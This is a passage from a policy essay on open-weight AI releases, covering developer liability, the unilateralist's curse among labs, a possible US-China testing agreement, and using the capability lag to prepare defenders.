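Developers may also be more careful if they have to pay for the harm their models do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This wording fits an agent that breaks into a company by mistake better than one that follows a criminal's orders.

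No court has yet decided whether publishing weights that later enable a large attack is negligent, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A victim who sued would have to show that the attacker used the developer's model, that the model made a difference and that the developer should have foreseen the harm. If someone else had removed the safeguards, the developer could blame that person.

Even a clear rule might have little effect on a small developer. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. If victims could trace the damage to the model in one case out of ten, and the developer could pay at most $1 billion, then

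*expected cost to the developer = 1% × 10% × $1 billion = $1 million*

Under liability law, the developer would face only a hundredth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help cover damages the developer couldn't pay, but it wouldn't help trace the attack. Courts would struggle to collect from a Chinese company with no American assets, so liability would restrain Amazon or Meta much more than Moonshot. It also works better for harm on the scale of a data breach than for a pandemic, which no company could pay for.

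### What one lab's restraint achieves

Suppose three labs each develop an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill. Lab A could publish on 1 January, Lab B on 1 April and Lab C on 1 August.

| Labs that hold back | First public download | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 January | None |
| A | 1 April | 3 months |
| A and B | 1 August | 7 months |
| B and C | 1 January | None |

Holding back a model's weights delays access to dangerous capabilities only if every lab that is further ahead also holds back, and only until the next lab publishes. Labs that hold back also lose users to the one that publishes. Lab A might therefore publish in January because it expects Lab B to publish in April, even though waiting would give hospitals three more months to secure their systems.

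The chance that someone publishes also grows with the number of labs. If each of five labs has an 80% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The least worried lab effectively decides for all of them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

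Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview comes close to the first case of restraint in the table. It gave selected defenders about four months to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 made nearly the same exploit-writing ability publicly available. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes from the June order that such restrictions are hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. They can still be worthwhile for a limited time if defenders get access during that time.

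### An agreement between the United States and China

The labs closest to publishing a dangerous model are in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two governments could delay a dangerous release for longer than any national law. The agreement could cover only models above a set level of biological or hacking skill, and ban their publication until they pass certain tests.

Compliance would be easier to check than with most arms control agreements, because each country would quickly notice if the other's labs published a model that broke the rule, and could test the weights itself. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so testing doesn't have to wait for publication. But weights published in violation would stay public, so the agreement would have to prevent even the first violation.

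The United States and China have made a narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required little of either side. A limit on open weights would currently burden China more than the United States, because the best-known Chinese labs publish the weights of their strongest models and the best-known American labs do not. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a limit as an attempt to protect American companies, especially alongside chip controls and accusations of theft.

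Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. They could impose such limits for commercial reasons without making any model safer, so the discussions are weak evidence that China would accept joint tests. The United States would probably need a law like MONITOR or SAFE before it could promise that American labs would comply with such tests.

Biology is the most promising subject for a first agreement between the two governments. Both countries would suffer in a pandemic, and few users need a model that can help make a virus more dangerous. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, because both governments want the capability for themselves and ordinary programmers need models with much of the same ability. Even a successful agreement would work only until a lab in a third country caught up, unless that country joined.

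### Using the lag to prepare

Governments can also assume that a dangerous capability will become public and prepare before it does. Mishcon de Reya compares this with cryptography, where engineers design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows the method. The firm argues that keeping weights closed may delay the long-term outcome but won't change it.

Defenders can start preparing when a closed model first shows a new hacking skill. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, the developer could give software makers access to the closed model in the first weeks, and governments could pay for people to check and fix the flaws it finds. Hospitals and power companies could install their yearly updates early. Owners of software that nobody maintains would need to replace it or disconnect it from the internet. That often takes longer than the lag, so they would have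 to start before the closed model appeared.

This approach doesn't depend on Chinese labs or on knowing who the attackers are, and it also protects against closed models and human hackers. But it is expensive, and owners of vulnerable systems have often put off cheaper repairs. It also works poorly if the lag shrinks to two months, as it did by one measure when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

In biology, the lag is too short for most preparations. Governments can't build vaccine factories or improve ventilation in public buildings within a few months, so they need to begin before tests show that a model is dangerous. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would be quicker to introduce.
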